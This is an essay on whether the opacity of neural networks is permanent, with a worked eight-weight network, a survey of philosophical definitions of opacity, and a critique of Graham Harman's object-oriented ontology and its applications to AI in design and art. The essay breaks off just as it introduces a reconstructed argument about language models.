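# Whether the opacity of advanced AI is permanent, and what explanations can be demanded

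## What opacity means when every number in the network can be read

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Programmers choose the kind of arithmetic, but an automatic procedure called training sets most of the numbers, adjusting them until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Deep networks, which have many layers, run today's chatbots, sort medical images and predict the shapes of proteins. People often call them black boxes, or opaque, meaning that nobody can fully explain why a network gave a particular output.

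A neural network is called a "black box" even though its developers can normally read and change every number in it, along with all the code and training data. Mcneill (2020), in *AI3SD Video*, a recorded seminar talk, pointed out that this is puzzling, because it is unclear which explanation designers lack if they have complete access to the mechanism. But access alone does not explain the network's outputs. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia survey, reports that even computer scientists struggle to understand why a system produces a certain output for a given input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, attribute this difficulty to training, in which "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

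Some philosophers think this kind of gap is permanent because nothing can be fully known, while many researchers treat it as unfinished work. The two groups may be talking about different gaps. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, finds no agreed definition of opacity in the literature on AI, and Raleigh and Knoks (2025), in *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks*, were still trying to clarify the term.

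### A network of eight numbers

Here is a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is either 0 (off) or 1 (on):

- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
- output = h1 − 2·h2

The expression max(0, z) means "z if z is positive, otherwise 0". Engineers call h1 and h2 hidden units because they are neither inputs nor outputs. The network has eight weights: four 1s that multiply the inputs going into the two units, the shifts 0 and −1, and the numbers 1 and −2 that multiply h1 and h2 at the end. (Engineers call the shifts biases, but here "weights" includes them.) The weights stay the same for every input, while the values of h1 and h2, called activations, depend on the input.

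| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on. A reader who has worked through the rows also knows how the network produces this result: h1 counts the inputs that are on, h2 comes on only when both are, and the last step cancels the count when it reaches two. Knowing this is more useful than having the table because the reader can predict the effect of a change without working out a new table. If the −2 is changed to −1, a count of two will drop to one instead of zero, so the network will output 1 when at least one input is on.

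Even this explanation has limits. The output rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, then falls, so inputs of 0.5 and 0.5 also give an output of 1, although neither input is on. The eight numbers also don't show what the inputs stand for, which could be two switches for a staircase lamp or two votes. Greif makes this point about computer models in general. The same few operations can model almost anything, so the individual elements usually don't resemble the thing modelled, and people have to supply the meaning when they interpret the whole.

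Training can set the eight numbers. A program measures how far the output is from the right answer and then moves every weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error. In symbols, the weights θ become θ − εg, where g is the gradient (the rate at which the error grows as each weight grows) and ε is a small step size. Suppose the last weight starts at −1 and the other seven are already right. The output for the input (1, 1) is then 1 instead of 0. If the error is half the squared difference, its gradient for that weight is 1, and a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to −1.1. After 22 such steps the weight is about −1.9, so the network subtracts nearly two when both inputs are on, although nobody decided that it should.

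Large networks do the same kind of arithmetic, but some have hundreds of billions of weights. Reading 100 billion of them at one per second would take a person more than 3,000 years. The number of routes through a network grows even faster than the number of weights. In a particle-physics network with five hidden layers of 300 units each, a signal can take about 2.4 trillion routes from the first of those layers to the last. The small network was also easier to understand because its function had a name before anyone looked inside. Nobody can write down in advance the function that a chatbot computes, which is why developers train chatbots instead of programming them.

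### Opaque to whom, and when

Most writers start from a definition that the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys gave in 2009, which Greif quotes. A process is epistemically opaque to a knower X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X's own nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Opacity in this sense depends on the knower and the time, not just on the network. The eight-weight network is opaque to a child who cannot yet subtract, and it was probably opaque to most readers until they reached the table. Greif takes "essential" to mean that a knower has no realistic way past its actual limits, not that knowledge would be impossible in every conceivable world.

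Boge and Grünke (2019), in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, wrote these definitions in logical notation and added a third level, fundamental opacity. Let R(i, X, t) mean that item i is relevant to X at t, and K(X, i, t) that X knows it then. Leaving out their condition that X keeps its nature, the levels come to this:

- opaque to X at t: ∃i [R(i, X, t) ∧ ¬K(X, i, t)], some relevant item is unknown to X at that time;
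- essentially opaque to X: ∀t ∃i [R(i, X, t) ∧ ¬K(X, i, t)], at every time X is missing some relevant item;
- fundamentally opaque: ∀X ∀t ∃i [R(i, X, t) ∧ ¬K(X, i, t)], every knower is missing some relevant item at every time.

The order of the symbols matters for any argument about permanence, because "at every time there is an item that X does not know" does not entail "there is an item that X never knows". Anyone with access can look up any weight in a large model, but nobody can take in all of them. So a system could be essentially opaque to human beings, and people could still get an explanation of a particular decision if they asked for one.

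Whether a network is opaque also depends on what "relevant" means. The computer scientist Jason Yosinski told Nautilus that to have some understanding of a certain network "you'd have to have some understanding of these 60 million numbers". If that means each of them, no human could do it. Boge and Grünke count an item as relevant only if it helps to justify accepting the output or gives insight into how the process leads from input to output. Insight, an idea they take from the physicist Richard Feynman, is the ability to tell what an equation does without solving it. Foreseeing the effect of changing −2 to −1 was this kind of insight. By this standard, a large network's opacity depends on whether it has true descriptions short enough to learn, and we can't tell that from its number of weights.

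To find out whether machine learning is fundamentally opaque, Boge and Grünke bring in Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that can calculate vastly faster than any human. The demon could follow every step of a network's training and use. They conclude that the opacity of these steps is contingent, since it comes from the limits of the knower. (They concede that following the steps is not yet understanding them, but they think the demon would be very well placed to understand.)

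Boge and Grünke are less sure what a network's success reveals about the world, a difficulty they call model-opacity. Their example is an experiment by the physicist Chang and colleagues, who trained networks to pick out simulated particle collisions that involved a hypothetical new particle. The physicists then reweighted the data so that the mass reconstructed from the decay products carried no information. In one version of the experiment, the network's performance fell to chance, which showed that it had relied on the mass. In another, the network still did better than chance until the physicists also removed the information carried by a quantity related to the angles at which the products fly off. The method worked well, but the physicists knew which quantities to try because they had put the physics into the simulation themselves. They would have no such list for an unknown phenomenon,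 and Boge and Grünke speculate that even the demon might then be at a loss. That would limit what can be inferred about nature's laws from a successful predictor, but it would not prevent anyone from understanding the network's own workings. Boge and Grünke also hold that every kind of opacity they identify has parallels in science done without computers.

### Why the output, and why these weights

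Someone who asks why a network gave an answer may want to know how its weights turned the input into that answer, or how its training data led to those weights. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, calls a network inference-opaque when human experts cannot, upon inspection, say why in general it predicts an output from an input. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how in general its weights resulted from its training data.

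Writers have blamed five properties of deep networks for their opacity: size, continuous values, nonlinear steps such as max(0, z), hidden units that stand for nothing in particular, and training on small batches of examples in a certain order. Søgaard tests each property separately by adding it to a model that everyone finds transparent, such as a small decision tree (a few nested if-then rules), and checking whether the model becomes opaque.

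Size alone can make inference opaque. No reader can follow a tree with a million nested conditions, even though each condition is plain. Size alone does not make training opaque, because in some very large models each number is a simple statistic that anyone could recompute from the data. Training in ordered batches is enough to make training opaque, even in a network with only two weights, if thousands of examples have adjusted each weight in a sequence that nobody recorded. That sequence does not affect how opaque inference is, since a network's random initial weights could by chance match the weights of a trained network, and the two networks would be equally easy or hard to read. According to Søgaard, the other three properties are not enough for either kind of opacity, because small models with continuous values, nonlinear steps or hidden variables remain easy to follow.

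Søgaard then proposes the bold hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque, though he grants that he has no proof that size is the only cause. Boge disagrees in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, writing that even in rather small networks that a person could inspect, it is not at first clear what the individual units are doing. The disagreement looks smaller when we consider how long inspection takes. Eight bare numbers on a page are obscure only for the first minute or ten. If "upon inspection" allows for that time, both men can be right, and what distinguishes large networks is that no one knows how long the inspection would have to last.

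If size is the main obstacle to understanding inference, the remedy is a good summary. Søgaard compares it to a one-page summary of a long novel, where every cut that makes the page easier to read risks making it less faithful to the book. A lost training history is a worse problem. Developers who stored the order of the data and the random starting numbers could in principle rerun the training, but that would recover the steps without explaining why they produced the result they did.

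### Four claims that go by one name

"AI is opaque" can mean that someone denies access to the system, that understanding it takes too much work today, that humans can't understand it, or that no knower of any kind could understand it completely. People switch between these meanings, often within a paragraph, though different evidence bears on each.

Whether someone is denying access can be established by checking who holds the files and which contracts or laws let others see them. In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine group secrecy with lack of skill and sheer complexity as causes of "access opacity". That grouping is reasonable for some purposes, but secrecy differs from the other two causes because the owner of the files can end it in an afternoon. People who receive the weights can then read the same numbers as the developers, but they also face the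 same difficulty in understanding them.

The track record of research is evidence of how much effort it takes to explain a network. One would want to know how many hours it takes to explain a given behaviour, whether the explanation survives tests, and how both change as models grow. The record so far is mixed. In their survey, Barez and colleagues recount that by mid-2024 researchers could extract features (patterns in the activations that they identify with a concept) from models with billions of weights. They also describe a gap between what models do and how well people understand the way they do it, and warn that the gap may widen with scale. Neither point settles much about whether opacity is permanent, because a method that fails this year may have a better successor, and an explanation of one behaviour may leave many others unexplained.

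Someone who holds that understanding is beyond human beings therefore needs to show why no better method would help, not just list failures. A proof that every adequate explanation is too long for a person would show this, as would good evidence that people cannot absorb explanations known to be correct. If even one person learns how a large model does something, that counts against the claim for that case. The claim also depends on which human beings are meant. It is plainly true of any large model for one person reading weight by weight with a pencil, but it is much harder to establish for a research community with computers. Boge and Grünke argue that people can divide the labour and use instruments they understand well enough. The philosopher Kaminski and colleagues, whom they discuss, are doubtful, because relying on other people and instruments brings in further opacity.

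The claim that nobody could ever know a thing completely is of a different kind. Graham Harman calls what always remains unknown "withdrawal", and in his philosophy it applies to hammers as much as to software. No experiment could refute the claim, since any successful explanation of a network would still leave something out, so only philosophical argument can count for or against it. It also cannot explain why a chatbot's developers understand their network less well than a reader of the table above understands the eight-weight network, because it applies to both. Nor does it establish fundamental opacity, which requires that some *relevant* element always stays unknown, because what remains unknown might not matter to the person asking.

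### Understanding the model and explaining it to someone

Interpretability and explainable AI both try to reduce opacity. Barez and colleagues define interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. The methods of explainable AI, and the rules that call for them, are meant to give people reasons they can follow. The two fields overlap, and some writers use the terms interchangeably. But many explainable AI methods are post hoc, which means that a separate procedure produces an account of the output afterwards and leaves the model unchanged. Such an account can be easy to understand but unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't match what the model computed. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that because of the nature of the opacity, the field often has to offer understandable explanations with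 no fuller and more faithful ones behind them.

A second network, also defined by eight numbers, computes g1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and g2 = max(0, x2 − x1), and outputs g1 + g2. It gives the same four answers as the network in the table, but it compares the inputs instead of counting them. "It checks whether the two inputs differ" is therefore a clear explanation that fits all four outputs of the counting network but is false about how that network works. For the inputs 0.5 and 0.5, the counting network gives 1 and the comparing network gives 0. Someone who has only the four answers cannot know which network produced them, but someone who reads the weights can tell without trying a fifth input.

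## Harman's hammer and the claim that no thing can be fully known

Object-oriented ontology is a theory that the American philosopher Graham Harman began to develop in Chicago at the end of the 1990s and set out in his first book, *Tool-Being* (2002). Ontology is the study of what exists and what it takes for something to exist. Harman argues that the world consists of objects, and that every object has more to it than any person or thing can ever grasp. He calls this withdrawal. In *Skirmishes* (2020), he replied to eight writers who had discussed the theory, some friendly and some hostile, and his position is often clearest in these replies.

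Harman calls something an "object" if nobody can explain it away by pointing to its parts, its effects or its relations with other things. This includes far more than solid things. The philosopher Stephen Mulhall, who reviewed Harman's 2018 book on the theory for the London Review of Books, lists electrons, forests, married couples, the Dutch East India Company and Sherlock Holmes among the examples.

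### A hammer at work and a hammer that breaks

The theory grew out of a few pages in *Being and Time* (1927), in which the German philosopher Martin Heidegger describes how people use tools. A carpenter whose work is going well concentrates on the shelf she is building and barely notices her hammer unless it breaks. Heidegger called the unnoticed tool ready-to-hand and an object someone looks at present-at-hand. He thought philosophers since Plato had wrongly taken the second as their model for everything.

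Harman thinks it is shallow to read this, as many commentators do, as a contrast between practice and theory, or between what people know implicitly and what they can spell out. The carpenter relies on the hammer's weight and hardness, and a metallurgist with a microscope studies its grain, but neither deals with the whole hammer. Using or looking at a thing is not the same as being it, so practice gets no closer to the hammer than theory does.

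Harman also uses the broken tool to argue against Heidegger, who wrote that "taken strictly, there 'is' no such thing as an equipment". Heidegger meant that each tool is what it is only within a whole system of tools and purposes. In a bridge, the bolts, girders and cables disappear into the job of holding people up. But if a trestle gives way, that trestle has failed, not the bridge as a whole. Harman concludes that the trestle was something in its own right all along, with weaknesses that made no difference while the bridge held.

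Peter Wolfendale, who published a hostile book on Harman in 2014, objects that Heidegger was describing how people understand things, and that Harman has discarded this framework. Harman replies that he never claimed to follow Heidegger's intentions. He thinks the analysis is true beyond the cases Heidegger applied it to, and that anyone who insists it can only be about people is assuming the point in dispute.

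That seems a fair defence of a free reading, but it means the argument can't rely on Heidegger's authority, and the hammer shows rather little on its own. A tool that breaks had features nobody had noticed, but it doesn't follow that nobody could have noticed them. The carpenter who now looks at the handle may well find the crack. Mulhall similarly argues that damage to a hammer is what leads people to investigate it as a material object, and that nothing in Heidegger's analysis rules out their succeeding.

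### Fire, cotton and ice

Harman extends his claim to relations that don't involve people. He borrows an example from medieval Islamic philosophy, a fire burning a piece of cotton. *Abject Withdrawal?* (Booth, 2021), a study of the theory's use in environmental thought, recounts his point that the cotton's smell makes no difference to the fire and the sparkle of the flames makes no difference to the cotton. Each affects the other through only a few features. Harman holds that the same is true of every relation, because "no relation can exhaust its relata" (the things it relates).

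Another of Harman's examples is an appliance standing on a frozen lake. While the ice holds, the appliance relates to the lake only as a firm surface. The ice can also melt, but the way the appliance rests on it now doesn't depend on that. When the ice melts, the appliance sinks. Neither the lake nor the appliance needs to be aware of anything for this to happen, and Harman denies that he gives minds to rocks. He does accept the word "polypsychism", which Mulhall explains as the view that to relate is to perceive, rather than that everything that exists perceives.

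Wolfendale's main complaint is that Harman conflates knowledge with causation. A speaker who refers to something can succeed or fail, because she is trying to pick it out. A fire isn't trying to do anything, so it cannot fail to grasp the cotton it burns in the way that a belief can fail to be true. Harman answers that he never said objects strive. People infer that the world may differ from their experience of it, and he thinks they can likewise infer that one object may differ from what it is for another. He sees no good reason to accept the first inference and reject the second.

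Harman is right that contact can be partial without anyone aiming at anything. However, partial contact is less than he needs. The example supports the first of these claims, and withdrawal sounds like the second:

- ∀r ∃f (r misses f): for every relation, there is some feature that it misses;
- ∃f ∀r (r misses f): there is some feature that every relation misses.

The order of the symbols matters here, as it did in the definitions of opacity in the previous section. The fire does not interact with the cotton's smell, but a person with a working nose can smell it. Booth complains that all the hidden properties in Harman's favourite examples are freely available to human beings.

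Mulhall has a different worry about the example. He thinks someone can believe that fire really acts on cotton, and that this deserves a philosopher's attention as much as human experience does, while also believing that the two relations differ in kind. Harman accepts that people think, plan and dream and that cotton does not, but he rejects a picture of the universe with human thought on one side and everything else on the other. He may be right to reject it, but someone could do so and still hold that people know some things completely.

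### Real objects, sensual objects and how anything happens

Because no relation takes in the whole of a thing, Harman distinguishes the real object, which exists whether or not anything relates to it, from the sensual object, which exists only within a relation. Both kinds have qualities, which gives four terms. For a lemon they come out roughly like this:

| | Object | Qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Real | the lemon itself, apart from all contact with it | the features that make it this lemon |
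| Sensual | the lemon that someone sees, one and the same as they turn it round | the colours, outlines and tastes that keep changing |

The sensual row comes from Edmund Husserl, Heidegger's teacher. Someone watching a blackbird in the garden gets a slightly different view of it at each moment but takes it to be one bird throughout. So the bird as seen is more than a bundle of momentary views. Harman bases the real row on an argument from the seventeenth-century philosopher Leibniz, who held that things without qualities would all be alike.

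Husserl believed that the senses give people an object's changing qualities, and that the intellect can then pick out the essential ones. Harman denies that the intellect gets any closer to the real object than the senses do, so the table's distinction between real and sensual does not match the difference between thinking and seeing. A chemist who works out what makes a lemon sour has learned more about the sensual lemon but is no closer to the real one.

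If real objects never touch each other, it is hard to see how one could affect another. Harman's answer is indirect, or vicarious, causation, in which two real things affect each other only through a sensual version, and in doing so form a new, larger object with both as parts. He finds forerunners among the Ash'arite theologians of medieval Basra, who taught that God is the only cause, so that a fire never burns cotton by its own power. He reads Hume and Kant as giving the human mind the role these theologians gave God, whereas he wants no privileged go-between.

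Blake, in *More Monist Idealism*, a review of Harman's essay collection *Bells and Whistles*, asks how a withdrawn object could ever "de-withdraw", and says that Harman can only declare that it does. In *Skirmishes*, Harman defends indirect causation mainly by attacking the assumption that only science may discuss how lifeless things interact. Even if he is right, this doesn't answer Blake's question. Suppose the fire touches only the sensual cotton, and the real cotton ends up as ash. Then the fire affected the real cotton by acting on the sensual cotton, and it is unclear why this shouldn't count as contact with the real cotton.

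### Parts, effects and Latour's black boxes

People can explain what something is by saying what it consists of or what it does. Harman thinks neither answer captures the thing. He calls reducing a thing to its parts "undermining", reducing it to its effects "overmining", and doing both at once, as many theories do, "duomining".

Harman likes to illustrate this with a table. The physicist Arthur Eddington wrote that he had two tables, the familiar one and the one physics describes, which is mostly empty space with tiny charged particles moving quickly through it. Harman objects that the particles are not yet a table and that the familiar table is only the table as people encounter it. He claims there is a third table that is neither. Blake thinks Harman has misread Eddington and that Eddington was arguing against reduction. Harman argues against undermining by pointing to properties that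 appear only in the whole. For example, water puts out fires, although hydrogen burns and oxygen feeds flames.

Harman accepts some reductions. He agrees that the morning star and the evening star are just Venus, and that the "witch" whom villagers blamed for their troubles was a string of coincidences. Mulhall objects that if objects are whatever survives a fair attempt at reduction, then a sensible reductionist believes in the same objects, and the theory amounts to advice not to prejudge what can be reduced. Harman replies that the two sides still disagree about the objects that survive. A reductionist who accepts that Boris Johnson exists still explains him by his DNA and upbringing, or by the commotion he has caused, and Harman does not. This answers the charge of triviality, but Harman's position then depends on whether there is more to Johnson than anyone could describe in these ways.

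Harman uses an argument of Aristotle's against overmining. The Megarians, a rival school, held that nobody is a builder except while building. Aristotle's objection is that if a thing were only what it is doing now, nothing in it could explain why it does something else tomorrow. This is a good argument against the Megarians, and it shows that things have abilities they are not using. But people can know about those abilities, as when they know that a sleeping woman is a builder. Harman says that the real object lies deeper than its abilities too, since an ability to affect other things is still a matter of relations, but the argument from change does not support that claim.

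Harman has to distinguish his position most carefully from that of an ally, Bruno Latour, the French anthropologist of science. Engineers call a device a black box when they need to know only what goes in and what comes out. Latour extended the term to anything that works so reliably that people stop asking what is inside it, such as an overhead projector during a lecture. Like Heidegger's hammer, the projector draws attention when it fails. Repairers then open it and find parts, each of which is another black box that someone could open.

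Harman takes from Latour's black box the idea that a unit can be of any size or kind, and that opening one leads to more units and never to a bottom layer that explains them all. He also likes to quote Latour's maxim that there is "no transport without transformation", meaning that nothing moves from one place to another unchanged. But Latour defines a thing by what it does to other things, which Harman calls overmining. Opening the box doesn't solve this problem, because it exposes only parts that a repairer could reach with a screwdriver, not what Harman says withdraws.

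### The argument in six steps

Harman doesn't set out his case in numbered steps, and he complains when Wolfendale divides it into five propositions. But his replies in *Skirmishes* contain an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A relation to a thing is not that thing. Seeing, using, describing or burning a tree is not being a tree.
2. What a relation yields belongs to the relation. A botanist's fact about a rose is really a fact about the botanist's relation with the rose.
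3. The form of a thing (the inner structure that makes it what it is) cannot pass into anything else without becoming a different form.
4. To know a thing directly, even in part, a knower would have to possess some of its form unchanged.
5. So nobody knows anything directly, even in part.
6. Steps 1 to 4 do not depend on anything special about minds, so no object makes direct contact with another object either.

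The first step is surely true, and readers may feel that it already settles the matter. It doesn't. Let T be a tree and K the most complete knowledge of it that anyone could have. K is not T, so there is at least one property that T has and K lacks:

K ≠ T, therefore ∃P [P(T) ∧ ¬P(K)].

A tree has bark and knowledge of the tree does not, but that knowledge can still include the fact that the tree has bark. Similarly, the written record of a finished game of noughts and crosses is not a game, but it can list every move. To prove that something about the tree is unknowable, Harman would have to show that the tree has a property nobody could know it has.

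Wolfendale likewise suggests that a person may only ever grasp some of a thing's features, even if no particular feature is ungraspable in principle. He calls this a quantitative excess and accuses Harman of wrongly inferring a qualitative excess from it. Harman replies that a botanist who knows 1,000 facts about roses would get no nearer to the rose by learning more, because a rose does not consist of facts. In the same way, even an infinite number of views of a house would not add up to a house.

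That is true, but it makes the conclusion milder than it first sounded. Harman is now saying that truths about a rose are a different sort of thing from the rose itself, and no longer that some of those truths are out of reach. Someone who wants to know why a rose has black spots on its leaves is looking for a truth about the rose, and this claim gives no reason to think they can't find it.

To support any stronger conclusion, Harman needs the third step, that forms change whenever they travel. He defends it with a question he first put to the French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux, who believes that mathematics can capture what things are like in themselves. If the same form were in a lemon and in perfect knowledge of the lemon, what would make them two things rather than one? The usual answer is that the form is in matter in the lemon but not in the knowledge. Harman thinks formless matter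 is a fiction, so he concludes that the forms themselves must differ.

A floor plan suggests another answer. A room four metres by three and a plan of it four centimetres by three have sides in the same ratio. Their differences in size, thickness and use explain why the plan is not the room, without any appeal to formless matter. The two share one form and differ in many others, and a carpet cut to the measurements on the plan will fit the floor.

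Harman would answer that an object is a system, not a bundle of forms that people can remove one at a time, and that a form taken out of the system becomes a different form. The dispute seems to depend mainly on this claim. It is true of some things, such as a line of verse that means one thing in its poem and another on a greetings card. But the ratio of four to three appears to stay the same when it is taken out of an object, and Harman gives no separate reason to think that everything is like the verse.

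Mulhall objects to the same step with an example from language. A simplified picture leaves things out, Mulhall says, but it need not include anything false. The sentence "This lemon has one leaf on its stalk" may be true or false, but it isn't false merely because a sentence is not a fruit. Harman responds with a more extreme claim, that "even a complete representation of an object would absolutely misrepresent it". He also says that when he described experience as simplified, distorted, false and fictional, he was using the words as synonyms to avoid repetition. That is hard to accept, because a hiker can rely on a simplified map but not on a false one, and Harman's argument depends on that difference.

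Mulhall suspects that Harman takes real knowledge to mean becoming the thing one knows, which nobody has ever wanted or could even describe. Harman denies this, saying that even the best possible knowledge would not fuse with its object and that a gulf would always separate the two. But Mulhall agrees that knowledge and its object are two things, and Harman still has not given a reason to call that a failure of knowledge.

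### Metaphor, and how to speak about what withdraws

Harman thinks that people can still approach real objects indirectly, above all through art, and he calls the effect allure. His stock example comes from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who discussed a line of poetry that likens a cypress to the ghost of a dead flame. The line gives the flame's qualities to the cypress. No ordinary cypress has such qualities, and the real cypress is out of reach, so the reader has to stand in for it, rather as an actor plays an absent character. The result is a new object made up of the reader and the flame's qualities. A plain statement that cypresses and flames are both narrow at the top gives information but needs no such performance.

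Mulhall asks how this can reveal anything about the cypress if it produces a new object. Harman answers that neither art nor philosophy is a form of knowledge. He says that Socrates loved wisdom but never claimed to possess it, and that a philosopher who wants results like those of science has misunderstood philosophy.

Harman does have a method outside poetry. In a book on the Dutch East India Company, he passed over most of the company's history and looked for the five or six moments when it combined irreversibly with something else and became a different sort of thing. Wolfendale wants criteria for separating what is essential to an object from what is accidental. Harman replies that any criterion would be external, such as which battle killed the most people or which cargo earned the most money, and that the task calls for a certain touch. But historians can argue that he picked the wrong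 moments. If evidence could show this, his choice was a claim to knowledge like any other. Otherwise, it is hard to see why anyone should prefer his list to another.

The most common objection to the theory is that it refutes itself. Blake objects that Harman says nobody can know real objects, then tells his readers that they exist and withdraw. Blake adds that Harman cannot give an example of one, since every example would come from the sensual side. Mulhall also makes the first point, and Harman replies that people often speak about something without having it directly before them. He could say that Mulhall will face consequences for his review, for instance, without being able to list them. Saying that something exists outside thought is itself a thought, but that does not turn the thing into one.

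This clears him of contradiction, but if indirect statements about real objects can be true, and people can have good reasons for believing them, then the same must go for indirect statements about a particular tree. Even if botany were entirely indirect, people could still use it to find out why the tree is dying. Harman admits much of this. Blake quotes him as writing in *Bells and Whistles* that human knowledge deals with "simulacra or phantoms", but in *Skirmishes* he says that he has never opposed knowledge, and that people do know about objects through their parts and their effects. For many purposes, those are the things people want to know.

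Blake also objects that withdrawal has no degrees. Harman seems to accept this, since he means withdrawal to apply to everything in the same way. It therefore cannot explain why people understand some things better than others.

Booth, writing after *Skirmishes*, turns these worries into a dilemma. If withdrawal is absolute, nothing about the real object is ever available. Harman then cannot describe what happens between the fire and the cotton, because by his own account he has only a further object, his own relation to their relation. If withdrawal is modest, the real object is hidden only as the far side of a coin is. Nobody sees both sides at once, but anyone can turn the coin over, so nothing about it is hidden in principle. Booth thinks Harman intends the absolute version, and Harman's rejection of contact that is "direct but partial" supports this reading. Harman's distinction between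 direct and indirect access might help him defend the absolute version, but only if he can explain how an indirect description of the fire and the cotton could be wrong.

Booth also has a moral objection, drawn from Simone de Beauvoir. In *The Second Sex* she wrote that when a man who calls women mysterious fails to understand a woman, he treats the mystery as a fact about her instead of admitting his ignorance, and so avoids having to ask. Booth fears that a doctrine of universal withdrawal invites people to treat the rest of nature the same way. The danger is real, but the theory gives nobody a good excuse. On Harman's view all people withdraw equally, so withdrawal cannot explain why a man understands one neighbour but not another.

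## A language model treated as a withdrawn object

In *For a Thought of Objects*, an interview about architecture, Harman (2022) counts far more than solid things as objects, so his theory already covers computer programs. If objects withdraw, then a chatbot does too. But the writers who have applied the theory to AI have mostly been more interested in art and design than in whether people can find out how a network works.

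### Harman on a network that draws plans

Tarp's *Graham Harman + Manuel DeLanda* (2019), an article in an architecture magazine, recounts interviews with Harman and the philosopher Manuel DeLanda about a neural network that had merged two floor plans into a third drawing. One plan was John Hejduk's Diamond Museum C of 1967 and the other was by a student, Amir Ashtiani. Asked who authored the result, Harman called it a "fusion" of Ashtiani and Hejduk, with the network as a "background condition". DeLanda also gave the network's programmer some credit. Both thought the output was worth little until a human critic had accepted, rejected or edited it. According to the article, which mostly paraphrases him, Harman regards AI as a new medium that takes skill and training to use well.

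None of this implies that the network's workings are unknowable. The carpenter's hammer is roughly a background condition while her work goes well, but people can still examine a tool they have been ignoring.

Nia (2024) argues in *AI as an "Object"* that Harman has dismissed generative AI (systems that produce text, images or music) too hastily and against his own principles. Spectatorship and curatorship have become central to Harman's thinking about art, and Nia criticizes him for reserving them for humans. Nia finds no reason for this restriction in Harman's own account of objects and calls it an apparent return to anthropocentrism.

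The objection is strong if Harman thinks humans are a special kind of being, because he denies this everywhere else. He could instead argue that the networks he has seen evaluate their own output poorly. He can treat all things as equally real without thinking they have the same abilities, and he already accepts that people dream and cotton does not. But that argument would depend on tests, and a conclusion about the networks of 2019 may be out of date. Either way, Nia and Harman disagree about what AI can do, which has little bearing on how much people can learn about it.

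### Alexa, and a plan to replace cities with forests

Design researchers at Lancaster University have used the theory more practically. *Design Research and OOO* (Lindley, Akmal and Coulton, 2020) describes five projects on networked household technology, whose subjects included a kettle, a living room, a pack of Tarot cards, a board game and an app. The theory helped the researchers generate ideas, analyse devices and develop design theory.

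In *Carpentered Diegetic Things*, Pilling and Coulton apply this idea to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. When someone speaks to Alexa, the device sends data to Amazon's servers, where software interprets the words and passes the request to a small program called a skill. Even the skill's developer does not deal with the language processing. Pilling and Coulton mapped the things involved, including data centres, speech recognition and other companies' business models. They then made an advertisement and a manual for an imaginary "Alexa Frankenstein Skill", through which Alexa would tell users about its own operations. Designers working from such a map might, for instance, have Alexa notify people when it monitors their personal data.

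Pilling and Coulton start from Harman's philosophy, on which nobody can fully know a thing, and they end by asking for more disclosure, so the theory doesn't have to be an excuse for secrecy. Amazon already knows whether it monitors personal data and could tell its users tomorrow. That information is very different from what Harman says withdraws, which is hidden from everyone.

Timothy Morton, a philosopher of ecology whose work object-oriented philosophers have taken up, introduced the term "hyperobject" for something so spread out in time and space that people only ever encounter pieces of it. Morton's main example is global warming. Another is the radiation from plutonium-239, which has a half-life of 24,100 years. Zeilinger (2022), in *AI Art as a Hyperobject-Like Portal to Global Warming*, compares AI with Morton's five characteristics:

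| Characteristic | Global warming | AI, according to Zeilinger |
|---|---|---|
| Viscosity: it clings to everything | sunburn, unseasonal rain, burnt trees | recommendation systems, surveillance, self-driving cars |
| Nonlocality: no single place contains it | local effects, but never the whole | systems spread across networks and cloud services |
| Temporal undulation: it exceeds human timescales | carbon from millions of years ago, warming for centuries ahead | predictions about the remote past or future |
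| Phasing: only slices of it come into view | a hurricane, a drought | computation in spaces with many dimensions |
| Interobjectivity: it appears through links between other things | ocean currents, rain, crops | chips, sensors, data and their many uses |

Zeilinger admits that the comparison with hyperobjects is imperfect. Morton describes hyperobjects as the longest-lasting things people know of, whereas AI stops running without electricity. The comparison also works best if AI is defined very broadly, to include its effects as well as the technology. AI in that sense may well be too large for anyone to survey. But someone who wants to know why a chatbot gave a certain answer is asking about one system, whose weights fit on a few disks.

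Harman thinks every object withdraws, but Morton's concept of a hyperobject covers only things that are large and spread out, so a hammer isn't one. Size and spread would make AI hard to know even if Harman were wrong about withdrawal.

Zeilinger accepts that people should demand explanations where a system may be biased or where a company uses secrecy to hide surveillance. But he worries that strict demands could waste much of AI's potential, because part of its power comes from its not being human. He gives the example of mathematical proofs too complex for a person to check. Software can now check such proofs step by step, so mathematicians can know that a theorem is true without being able to follow the argument. This is a good reason not to insist on readable explanations in mathematics, but a weaker one where no comparable checker exists, as when a bank turns down a loan.

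He also suggests that explanations can distract people. Carbon dioxide is an easy part of global warming to grasp, so travellers pay for trees to offset their flights and overlook the larger problem. But scientists have explained more about the climate, which is why people can tell that tree-planting isn't enough. This seems to be a reason to give better explanations rather than fewer.

Zeilinger is mainly interested in an art installation, *Asunder* (2019), by Tega Brain, Julian Oliver and Bengt Sjölén. Its AI system analyses environmental data, recommends measures such as replacing whole cities with forests, and shows aerial views of the result. Zeilinger thinks these impossible plans convey how enormous the problem is, and that an air of unknowability helps. That may well be true for gallery visitors, though unknowability would not help an auditor.

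### Why neither circuits nor behaviour would be the model

The argument below, that people can never fully understand a language model because it withdraws, is a reconstruction from Harman's general theory. None of these writers makes this argument, and Harman may not accept every step.

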